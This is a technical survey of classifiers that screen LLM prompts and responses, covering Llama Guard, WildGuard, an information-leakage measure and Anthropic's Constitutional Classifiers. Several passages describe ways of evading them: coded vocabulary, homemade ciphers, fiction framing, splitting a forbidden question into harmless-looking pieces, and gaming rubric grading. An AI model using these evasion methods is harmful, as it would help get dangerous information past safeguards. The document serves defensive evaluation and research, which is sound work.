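# Classifiers that flag harmful content an LLM response adds to its input

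## How a response can add harm to what the user wrote

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to a user's input. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails, so many developers also run a safety classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, usually "safe" and "unsafe". *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a typical layout in which one classifier screens the model's input and another screens its output. Some products have only one of the two, and a single classifier can also score both input and output in one call.

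Here, "prompt" means everything the model receives before it answers, including files and earlier turns of the conversation. The "response" is the text it then generates, and an "exchange" is a prompt together with its response.

Added harmful content is harmful information in a response that was not already in the prompt. For example, a user might ask a loosely worded but harmless question about why the law restricts certain chemicals, and the model might answer with a working procedure, including amounts, equipment and the order of the steps. The user has now learned how to do something harmful. If another user pastes in instructions for making a poison and asks for them in German, a faithful translation is also dangerous text, but it adds no harmful content because the user already had the same instructions in English.

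OpenAI (2025) draws this line in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The edition of October 27, 2025 lets a model translate, summarize, reformat or fix the grammar of a text the user has supplied, even if the model would have to refuse to write that text itself. The model may not supply missing parts, fix errors in instructions meant for a harmful act, or retrieve the dangerous text when the user gives only a link or title. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains very little from a transformed copy, and that plenty of other tools can translate or spell-check it. (OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, 2026; the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention this rule.) The Spec does not cover blocking by the wider system, so a separate classifier could still stop a translation that the Spec allows.

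Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, question whether a faithful translation is harmless. They cite the code of ethics of a professional translators' association, which requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also observe that a text on ways to bully people can do damage among French speakers once it is translated into French. The objection has some force, because OpenAI's argument covers the person who asks for the translation but not the people that person sends it to.

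### Four ways to judge an exchange

A prompt-only classifier runs before the model has written anything. It flags the request to translate the poison recipe, because the prompt contains the recipe, and it passes the vague question. Measured by added harm, both results are wrong. In a simpler example from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. A prompt-only classifier has to give both exchanges the same label. It also misses cases where a harmless prompt draws a harmful response. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, found that the response was more severe than the prompt in 40 of 1,250 hand-labelled exchanges, and 32 of those 40 began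 with a prompt that annotators had marked as entirely safe.

An output-only classifier reads the response without the prompt. The LLM judge in *ForeSight* (2026), for example, is told that it will receive only the assistant's text and must judge "that text alone for real-world harm". Such a classifier flags the working procedure, but it also flags the German recipe, because nothing in the German text shows where the recipe came from. Chu and colleagues saw this when they scored responses with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Averaged over nine models, about 51% of the dangerous texts they submitted for translation produced a response that the classifier flagged. That count suited their purpose because they regard such translations as harmful, but many of those flags would be errors for a developer who follows the Model Spec's reasoning.

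An exchange classifier reads the response together with its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic built, largely because attackers had learned to disguise responses. An attacker might tell the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it means a chemical reagent. The response then looks like cooking advice unless the classifier also has the prompt that explains the code.

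Seeing both the prompt and the response does not by itself make a classifier measure only the harm that the response adds. What it learns depends on the labels in its training data. In their formal description of the data, Cunningham and colleagues give each exchange a single label, 0 or 1, for the harmfulness of the whole exchange. A translated poison recipe will most likely be labeled 1, whether the user or the model supplied the recipe. Some judges use the prompt in a way that is even further from measuring added harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a survey and test of methods for scoring harmful output, includes judges that count a response as harmful only if its harmful content also addresses the user's request, which a faithful translation does.

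The remaining design is an explicit comparison, which scores only what the response added. It takes the same input as an exchange classifier and has a different target. Write *p* for the prompt and *r* for the response. An exchange classifier of the usual kind estimates

P(the exchange is harmful | *p*, *r*),

while a comparison estimates

P(*r* contains harmful content that is absent from *p* | *p*, *r*).

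Suppose a user pastes a harmful recipe that lacks a step and asks for a translation, and the model supplies the missing step without saying so. If labels cover the whole exchange, this translation and a faithful one both count as harmful, so the labels don't train the classifier to distinguish them. A classifier that compares the response with the input has to pass the faithful translation and flag the one with the added step.

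| Design | What it reads | Faithful translation | Translation with a missing step filled in | Vague question, working procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Prompt | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| Output-only | Response | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Exchange, whole-exchange labels | Both | Most likely flags | Flags | Flags |
| Comparison | Both | Passes | Flags | Flags |

An exchange classifier could learn to compare the response with the prompt if someone labelled its training data that way, but no published description of a deployed system appears to show one that does. The closest work is an offline study by Hu and colleagues, in which annotators rated each prompt and each response separately on the same four-point severity scale, and the researchers then compared the two ratings. This method compares only severity, so it can miss harmful content that the response adds. If a user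 asks for weapon instructions and the model provides them, both may receive the top rating, and the exchange then counts as unchanged even though every instruction is new.

Comparing a response with its prompt could miss harm that builds up over a conversation. The prompt includes earlier turns, so a user could collect a procedure one small piece at a time, with each response adding little to what the conversation already contained. Catching this would require tracking what the user had gained over the whole conversation. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines harm in a similar way, as information that an adversary gains from the model's outputs. The prompt may also contain text the user didn't write, such as a file, and its presence is weak evidence that the user has read or understood it.

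### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers score how strongly a text resembles the harmful examples in their training data, then flag it if the score reaches a threshold. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier as returning a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds, but developers who run their own classifiers choose theirs, and most of the practical debate about these systems is about where to set them. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

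Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the relative numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because each is measured within only one of those groups. The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the safeguard finally blocks, rightly or wrongly.

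Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because some users are trying to defeat the classifier. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce harmful information despite its safeguards. Recall on a fixed set of known jailbreaks is weak evidence of recall on new ones. Developers therefore also rely on red-teaming, recruiting people to attack the system and recording what gets through. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

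### Why most flags can be wrong

If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its roughly 595 flags are correct, a precision of about 16%.

In general, with recall *R*, false positive rate *F* and a harmful share *b* (the base rate),

precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*)).

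When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *F* is tiny too. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to about 17% here, so at a given base rate, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The next table holds recall at 95% and the base rate at 100 in a million, and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged, per million | Precision |
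|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The false positive rate of a real classifier can't be changed this freely, because raising the threshold to cut false positives also lowers recall. The base rate of 100 in a million is also only assumed for the arithmetic. At 1,000 in a million, about two thirds of the flags from the classifier with the 0.05% false positive rate would be correct.

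Benchmarks can hide the problem. XSTest, one of the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. On a mix like that, a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate would have a precision above 99.9%. The same classifier, with the same error rates, could have much lower precision in live use, but a reader who saw only the benchmark figure would expect almost every flag to be correct.

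This is why developers calibrate their thresholds to very low false positive rates, preferably on data that resembles ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their first exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false positives, but it is close to the false positive rate when harm is rare. In the worked example, the flag rate is 0.06% and the false positive rate is 0.05%.

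### What a classifier costs

The false positive rate measures how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first-generation classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million harmless queries. How much this matters depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that operators of consumer chat services may prefer to miss a few harmful cases, while operators of clinical or child-safety tools may accept many more false alarms.

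The classifier also adds computation. It has to process every exchange, including the overwhelming majority in which nothing is wrong, and a classifier large enough to make few mistakes needs a lot of computation at that volume. Anthropic reports that its first-generation system added 23.7% more computation. Its first exchange classifier improved on that system by reading both sides of the exchange, but used about 50% more computation than the earlier system.

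Checking responses also causes delays for users. A check on the prompt can run before or alongside the main request, so users may not notice it, but a check on the response may force the developer to hold back text that the model has already generated. Mishra and colleagues add that a classifier that waits for the complete response wastes the work of generating it whenever it blocks the response. Streaming classification, which scores the response while the model is still writing, avoids most of that waste but requires the classifier to judge unfinished sentences.

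## 2023 and 2024: filters that read the response, and harm defined as information gained

In 2023 a developer could check responses without training a classifier, by asking a language model whether each one was harmful. By mid-2024 Meta and the Allen Institute for AI had each released a small model trained for the job, and both read the prompt as well as the response. All of these systems are now out of date. Meta had released a second version of its model by June 2024, and Anthropic has since built classifiers that score a response while the model is still writing it and, in January 2026, one that reads the prompt alongside the response. The early systems are still useful to study because they show how reading the prompt helps a classifier and what the classifier can still miss.

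### Asking a second model

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested a response filter that needs no training. One model answers the user. A second call, to the same model or a different one, receives that answer with a fixed question, "Does the following text contain harmful content", and an instruction to reply yes or no. The second call never receives the user's prompt, so this is an output-only classifier. One advantage of leaving out the prompt is that a jailbreak usually depends on the prompt's wording, which can't affect the second call unless the first model repeats it.

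Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They obtained the harmful ones by modifying prompts from AdvBench, a public set of dangerous requests. They presented the requests to GPT-3.5 as fiction or as serving a good purpose, and had Llama 2 continue a sentence that already sounded like compliance. Each model then judged its own responses and the other model's. They also tested whether to put the question before the response or after it.

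| Filter | Responses from | Recall, question first | Recall, question last | False positive rate, question first | False positive rate, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless responses, including one on how to open a spreadsheet, when the question came first. Moving the question to the end reduced this to 9%.

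Phute and colleagues conclude that the method cuts the success rate of attacks to "virtually 0", which is a stronger claim than this test can support. The filter raised no false alarms on fifty harmless responses, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless responses without an error. The harmful responses were also easy to recognize, since the researchers picked out explicitly harmful ones by hand for Llama 2, and none of the attacks tried to fool the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could ask for the answer in code.

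An outside test was less favorable. *SafeDecoding* (2024) proposes a rival defense and compares it with this one on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. On Vicuna, the second call cut the success rate of one automated attack from 88% to 4%, but cut that of another, DeepInception, only from 100% to 88%. These rates overstate the harm because they count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Even so, GPT-4 rated the DeepInception responses at 3.00 on a five-point harm scale with the filter and 3.62 without it, so a lot of harmful text was still getting through.

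False alarms did even more damage. When Llama 2 screened its own answers, the filter replaced so many harmless ones with a refusal that the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.38 to 1.31. Vicuna's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.48. How well the method works therefore depends on the model that does the judging, and a developer cannot adjust a threshold when that model answers only yes or no.

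Phute and colleagues did not measure the overhead of the second call. *SafeDecoding* reports that the call raised the average time per generated token (a word or part of a word) by 18% on Vicuna and 45% on Llama 2. The increase is well below 100% because a model reads text much faster than it writes it, and the filter has only a few words to write. These figures measure time on small models and short tests, so they don't convert directly into the compute overheads that Anthropic reports. The per-token average also leaves out the wait for the first model to finish before the second call can start.

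### Llama Guard reads the pair

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe Meta's classifier of the same name, a further-trained version of Llama 2 7B. Its input has four parts: a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. To classify a prompt, the developer supplies only the user's message. To classify a response, the developer supplies both messages and asks about the model's. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories the text violates. Developers can use the probability it gives to the first word as a score and set their own threshold.

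In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the prompt safe and the response unsafe, under criminal planning. This is the simplest case of added harm, and a tool that gives one verdict for the whole conversation can't show whether the harm came from the prompt or the response.

A classifier can apply some of Meta's rules only if it sees the prompt. For example, when a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, the guidelines treat even an entirely supportive response as inappropriate unless it links to suitable health resources. A classifier that sees only the response can't apply this rule, because the response may not mention self-harm, and the same supportive words would be fine in reply to someone who had lost a chess game.

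The training data came from prompts that Anthropic had published from its own red-teaming. Inan and colleagues kept the first user message of each conversation and had a Llama model generate new responses, some cooperative and some not. Meta's red team then labeled the prompt and the response separately as safe or unsafe, with a category. Of the 13,997 resulting pairs, 6,769 had an unsafe prompt and 7,447 had an unsafe response. The training data must therefore have included at least 678 examples of an unsafe response to a safe prompt, where the harm appeared only in the response.

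On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 for responses, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation classifier. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarize precision across all levels of recall and have a maximum of 1. The comparison favors Llama Guard because the test labels follow the same policy as its training labels. Roughly half of the test items were unsafe, so the 0.953 is a poor guide to precision in live use. On ToxicChat, an outside set of real user prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.626, against 0.588 for OpenAI's classifier.

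Llama Guard is instructed to check whether the model's message contains unsafe content, regardless of whether the user had already supplied it. If a user asks for a translation of a poison recipe, Llama Guard would therefore presumably label both the request and a faithful translation unsafe. A developer could try to change this by rewriting the guidelines, since Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow whatever list of categories it receives. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised the score on OpenAI's test set from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples raised it to 0.872. But these experiments changed only which topics counted as harmful. A rule such as "ignore anything the user supplied" requires the classifier to compare two texts, which Llama Guard was not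 trained to do.

### WildGuard separates harm from refusal

The Allen Institute's WildGuard classifies, in a single call, whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the need for a separate refusal label with the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A model might explain how, or it might refuse because it misreads the question as violent. Both responses are harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them.

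Combining the labels separates cases that a single verdict would merge:

| Harmful request | Refusal | Harmful response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | The model refuses to explain how to stop a Python process |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model refuses to give bomb-making instructions |
| Yes | No | No | The user asks for a bomb and gets a recipe for a bath bomb |
| No | No | Yes | The user asks how to buy a tiger and is told to steal one |
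| Yes | No | Yes | The model writes bomb-making instructions, or translates ones the user pasted in |

With these labels, a developer can count unnecessary refusals separately from correct ones and look for exchanges where a harmless request drew a harmful response. But the last row doesn't separate instructions the model wrote from instructions the user supplied. It also includes translations in which the model filled in a missing step.

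This follows from how Rao and colleagues defined the labels. They told their test set's annotators not to let the request affect how they judged the response. WildGuard reads the prompt when it classifies a response, which may help it interpret the response, but it still predicts whether the response is harmful in itself.

Tests that don't distinguish a failure to refuse from a harmful response can be misleading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, ran unsafe prompts from XSTest through six open models, with and without various defenses, and counted how often the model failed to refuse. A self-examination filter changed that share by between −6 and +1 percentage points, and Llama Guard changed it by between −4 and +2. The increases are probably noise, since a filter that can only block responses shouldn't make a model accept more requests. The results are better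 evidence that these filters do little to increase refusals than that they miss harmful text, because a model can reply to an unsafe prompt with safe advice. A filter that judges responses should let that advice through, but this measure counts it as a failure.

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 are pairs of prompts and responses and the rest are prompts alone. Rao and colleagues generated most of the pairs by telling language models either to comply or to refuse, and used GPT-4 to check the results. Training on all three questions at once helped: the average score for response harm on public tests was 82.4, against 76.4 for a model trained on that question alone. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale to 100.)

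Response harm was still the hardest of the three to judge. On the institute's own test set, WildGuard scored 88.9 for prompt harm and 88.6 for refusal, but only 75.4 for response harm. Human annotators also agreed less about response harm (0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about refusal (0.72). Estimating added harm by comparing the prompt and response harm labels therefore means relying on the response label, the noisier of the two.

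Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard to filter a chat model's exchanges. It reduced the share of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 79.8% to 2.4%, and raised the number of refusals on 250 harmless prompts from none to one (0.4%). The system blocked an exchange if either the prompt or the response looked harmful, so these figures don't show how much reading the response contributed. The same method generated the test prompts and much of the training data, which probably made the test prompts easier to catch.

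### Harm as a change in what someone can infer

Llama Guard and WildGuard classify text as harmful or harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by David Glukhov and colleagues, instead measures how much closer a model's responses bring a person to the answer to a forbidden question. Under this definition, a response does no harm if it tells the person nothing new, even if it looks dangerous. Responses that look harmless can still do harm by supplying a missing piece of the answer.

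Suppose the forbidden question has one correct answer. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the person gives to that answer before talking to the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

leakage = *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits. If several answers would be dangerous to know, the definition sums this quantity over all of them.

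The logarithm measures the relative change in belief, so by itself it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, but a person whose belief has risen to only 0.009 still has almost no idea what the answer is. Multiplying by *p*₁ corrects for this, so the first rise counts as about 2.9 bits and the second as about 0.03.

Take a question with four possible answers that the person considers equally likely. Choosing among them takes two bits of information, since log₂ 4 = 2. A response that rules out two wrong answers leaves two, so it removes one bit of uncertainty. A response that only repeats the person's own text rules out nothing and removes none. This simple count of uncertainty differs a little from the paper's measure:

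| Response | Final belief in the correct answer | Uncertainty removed | Leakage by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's own text | 1/4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Rules out two wrong answers | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Identifies the correct answer | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Convinces the user of a wrong answer | 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The formula gives half a bit in the second row because the person is still only 50% sure. The last row shows why Glukhov and colleagues didn't use the standard measure of shared information. Someone who becomes certain of a wrong answer has no uncertainty left but has learned nothing dangerous.

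### A limit on leakage, and its price

Glukhov and colleagues then define what a safeguard would have to guarantee. It sits between the model and the user and can replace responses. An information censorship mechanism is a safeguard that keeps the expected leakage at or below a limit ε:

max E[leakage over *k* exchanges] ≤ ε.

The average, E, is over the responses the user might receive. The maximum is over every set of *k* prompts the user might send and every starting belief the developer wants to guard against. Because the maximum covers all prompts, the guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing a jailbreak.

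One mechanism that meets the limit for a single exchange works by chance. It returns the model's real response with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply, where

*t* = ε / (largest expected leakage from any single prompt),

or 1 if that ratio is above 1. If the worst prompt would leak two bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, then *t* is 5%. An ordinary user whose prompts go through the same mechanism gets a real response only 5% of the time, and so gets 5% of the model's usual value.

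This mechanism is crude, and a better one might withhold less. The paper therefore also gives a bound that holds for every mechanism that meets the limit. Let *U* be the answer that an ordinary user wants, *F* the answer to a forbidden question and *R* the response. Then

information about *U* in *R* ≤ ε + H(*U* | *F*) + (information in *R* about permitted answers to the forbidden question).

H(*U* | *F*) is the uncertainty about *U* that would remain for someone who already knew *F*. The inequality holds for every forbidden question on the developer's list, so the question with the smallest right-hand side gives the tightest upper bound.

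How much this matters depends on how closely the two questions are related. Knowing how to make a poison doesn't help explain the causes of the First World War, so H(*U* | *F*) is large for a history student and the bound hardly restricts what they can learn. If the facts a poisoner needs would also answer a toxicologist's question, H(*U* | *F*) is close to zero, and the toxicologist can learn little more than ε unless the response also makes a permitted answer to the forbidden question more likely. No filter, however accurate, can give the toxicologist those facts and keep them from a poisoner who sends the same prompt.

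### What the developer can't see

Leakage comes closer to measuring added harm than any label in Llama Guard or WildGuard, but calculating it requires knowing what the user believed beforehand. A response that identifies the correct answer leaks two bits to someone who was choosing among four equally likely options, but only 0.04 bits to someone who was already 97% sure. The developer doesn't see either person's beliefs, so the censorship limit assumes the worst starting belief on the developer's list. As a result, an expert loses responses that would have taught them almost nothing.

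The developer also can't rely on the prompt to show what the user knows, since a user may paste in a poison recipe in a language they can't read. A faithful translation adds nothing to the content of the prompt, but it may teach the whole procedure to a user who knew none of it. Here the information measure conflicts with the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, and the measure seems to reflect more accurately what the user gained.

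The paper's experiments avoid the problem by using a language model in place of the person. Glukhov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry and measured the probability a small model gave the correct option before and after it questioned a larger one. This works because the questions come with four options and an answer key. A request for a synthesis procedure has neither, and a small model's probabilities may be a poor guide to what a person would learn. The measure also gives every bit of information the same weight, whether it concerns a trivial detail or the step where most amateurs fail. And it misses harm that doesn't depend on new knowledge, since a ready-made scam email may teach a fraudster nothing and still save them hours of work.

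Small gains are a problem even when the developer can measure them. In the four-answer example, suppose one response rules out two wrong answers and a later response rules out the third. The responses leak 0.5 bits and 1 bit when scored separately, but 2 bits when scored together, because together they take the user from a 1/4 belief in the correct answer to certainty. A filter that blocked any single response leaking more than 1 bit would pass both. The paper's attack relies on this accumulation, splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combining the answers.

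A limit on total leakage has to be divided among all the exchanges it covers. Under the random mechanism with *t* at 5%, a user who repeated the worst prompt would have a 64% chance of seeing the real response within 20 attempts. The paper proves that when responses don't depend on one another in certain ways, the leakage over *k* exchanges is at most *k* times the limit for one. To keep the total over 100 exchanges to 0.1 bits, a developer relying on that result would have to allow only 0.001 bits per exchange. If the worst prompt leaks two bits, the mechanism would then return the real response about once in 2,000 attempts. The developer could set a looser limit by keeping a running total for each user, but a user could reset the total by starting a new conversation or opening a second account.

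## 2025: classifiers trained from written rules that watch the response as it is generated

Meta's red team labeled the training data for Llama Guard by hand. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead had language models generate the examples from a written list of rules. They could then cover a new subject or kind of attack by editing the rules. They also trained one classifier to score a response at every token, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

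### From written rules to training data

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list categories of restricted and permitted content in plain language. They might permit recipes for mustard, for example, and restrict recipes for mustard gas. Four steps turn them into training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes prompts across all the categories.
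2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. Another model then filters out any refusals.
3. Augmentation makes the examples more varied. Models translate them, paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, or do several of these at once. The meaning stays the same, so each new version keeps its original label.
4. A fixed pool of harmless prompts and responses, which came from contractors and not from customers' conversations, helps to hold down false positives.

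The permitted categories affect the classifier's robustness to attacks. In the constitution on chemical weapons, they include school chemistry and gardening advice, but also phishing scams and fake IDs. Those last two are harmful but outside the classifier's subject, so listing them as permitted trains the classifier not to flag them and leaves them to other safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues removed the examples generated from the permitted categories, robustness fell by over 40%, even though they kept the contractors' harmless pool. If a classifier gives high scores to both school chemistry and weapons chemistry, its developer has to raise the threshold to keep false positives within the limit, and more attacks get through.

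Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new jailbreaks to add to the training data, but many of these failed to get an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So they kept only the attacks whose responses overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer.

As with Llama Guard, the labels don't depend on who supplied a text. Translated examples keep their original label, which helps against an attacker who asks for the answer in German but presumably also makes the classifier flag faithful translations of harmful text the user supplied.

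### Why there were two classifiers

One classifier read only the prompt, and the other only the response. The second could not be misled by a jailbreak's wording, but it could miss a response written in code.

The prompt-only classifier had to cover that gap, so Sharma and colleagues trained it to block both prompts that ask for restricted information and prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise make the response unintelligible on its own. The instructions in its template apply the rule against codes regardless of topic, so a user who teaches the model a homemade cipher for a puzzle should expect a refusal. This arrangement also depends on the prompt-only classifier recognizing the code. By January 2026, Anthropic had found enough ways around the arrangement to replace the two classifiers with one that reads both the prompt and the response.

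### One label, many decisions

Each training example has one label for the whole response, but a classifier that watches the response as it is generated has to decide at every token whether to stop it. At token 20 of a 600-token answer, the model may not have written the harmful part yet.

The output-only classifier is a language model with an added "value head", which turns the model's internal activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1. Call the score at token *t* *s*ₜ. Training compares a prediction *p*ₜ at every token with the label of the full response, and adds up the errors:

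loss = Σₜ error(label, *p*ₜ) + λ × (error in predicting the next token).

The error at a token is −ln *p*ₜ if the response is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless. The last term maintains the model's ability to predict text, and λ is its weight.

The simplest choice is *p*ₜ = *s*ₜ, but it doesn't match how the system works. Once a score crosses the threshold, the response stops, and lower scores later on can't bring it back. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

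*p*ₜ = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

(The paper prints the maximum over earlier tokens only, which would leave the first token with no prediction, so the version here includes the current one.) During training they blended the two:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω)*s*ₜ + ω max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

Suppose a four-token response gets scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the predictions and the total error over the four tokens, leaving out the next-token term.

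| Prediction | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Error if harmless | Error if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score (ω = 0) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.89 | 5.47 |
| Halfway (ω = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.60 | 4.15 |
| Cumulative maximum (ω = 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.72 | 3.37 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop this response at the second token. If the response is harmless, stopping it is a false alarm, which the cumulative maximum penalizes about twice as heavily as the direct score does. If the response is harmful, the classifier has already caught it by the second token, and the cumulative maximum doesn't penalize the low scores that follow.

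However, the last three predictions in the bottom row all depend on the second token's score, so the scores at tokens 3 and 4 contribute nothing to training. Sharma and colleagues found that this can make training unstable, so they started ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

The cumulative maximum also reduces a problem with shared openings that Cunningham and colleagues later described. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless tokens, but only one becomes harmful. The opening appears once with each label, so the direct score that best fits both labels is 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

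Suppose the classifier scores the harmful ending near 1 and the harmless ending near 0, and let *q* be its score for each token of the opening. The direct method minimizes −2 ln *q* − 2 ln(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/2. Under the cumulative maximum, the last two tokens of the harmless response also score *q*, so the loss becomes −2 ln *q* − 4 ln(1 − *q*), and *q* falls to 1/3. A longer harmless ending would lower *q* further, but never to zero. A loss from 2026 addresses the problem more directly by giving more weight to tokens that already look harmful.

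A classifier that gives its verdict in words, as Llama Guard does, was more accurate than the value head on both prompts and responses. Sharma and colleagues used that kind for prompts but kept the value head for responses because it was simpler to run while the model was generating text. The value head can reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the response each time a token arrives.

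A classifier can also flag a harmful response too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 responses to jailbreak prompts. When the output-only classifier blocked a response, they cut it off at the token where generation would have stopped and had a language model judge the text before the cutoff. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, that text was already harmful. The share must be higher among responses that the output-only classifier stopped, since the prompt-only classifier blocked some attempts before there was any response to cut.

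### Grading an answer against an unguarded model

To test the system, Sharma and colleagues had to judge whether a response contained enough detail to be dangerous. They collected five answers to each test question from a helpful-only model. A language model then listed the key topics in each answer and merged the lists into a rubric of topics that the answers tended to share. A response earned one point for each topic it covered.

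The score a response needed to count as a successful jailbreak depended on how well the unguarded, helpful-only model did. That model's answers averaged 9.2 points on one 12-topic rubric. The threshold on that rubric was half the average, rounded up to 5 points, in the test with human attackers, and a quarter, rounded up to 3 points, in the automated tests. The automated tests also required another model to classify the response as answering the question. If an attacker had asked for an encoded answer, the automated grading decoded it first.

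The instructions for writing rubrics exclude words and phrases from the question, because rephrasing the question shouldn't earn points. The rubric therefore comes closer to measuring added harmful content than either classifier does. But it excludes only what was in the original question, and an attacker's full prompt may contain much more. Someone who pasted half the answer into the prompt could earn points when the model repeated it.

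Rubrics also give points to text that merely sounds right. Some attackers replaced the dangerous question with an innocent one about a similar process, or asked for very long answers that touched on many topics. One such response scored 8 out of 12 without naming the dangerous substance, while an unguarded answer to the real question scored 10. Sharma and colleagues examined several of these responses by hand and judged them much less useful than their scores implied. They concluded that attackers had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers. That seems plausible for the examples they show, but it also means that the scores are a rough measure of danger and can be too high or too low.

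### What the attackers managed

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports on three versions of the system, and their results are easy to mix up:

| Version | Subject | Classifiers built from | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% of traffic | Human attackers, over two months |
| Improved version | Same | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model | About 1.74% false positives | Prompts saved from the prototype's test |
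| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Computer-generated jailbreaks |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and estimates that 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on ten forbidden questions. Participants knew how the system was built. After submitting a report, they could learn which answers had passed and try once more.

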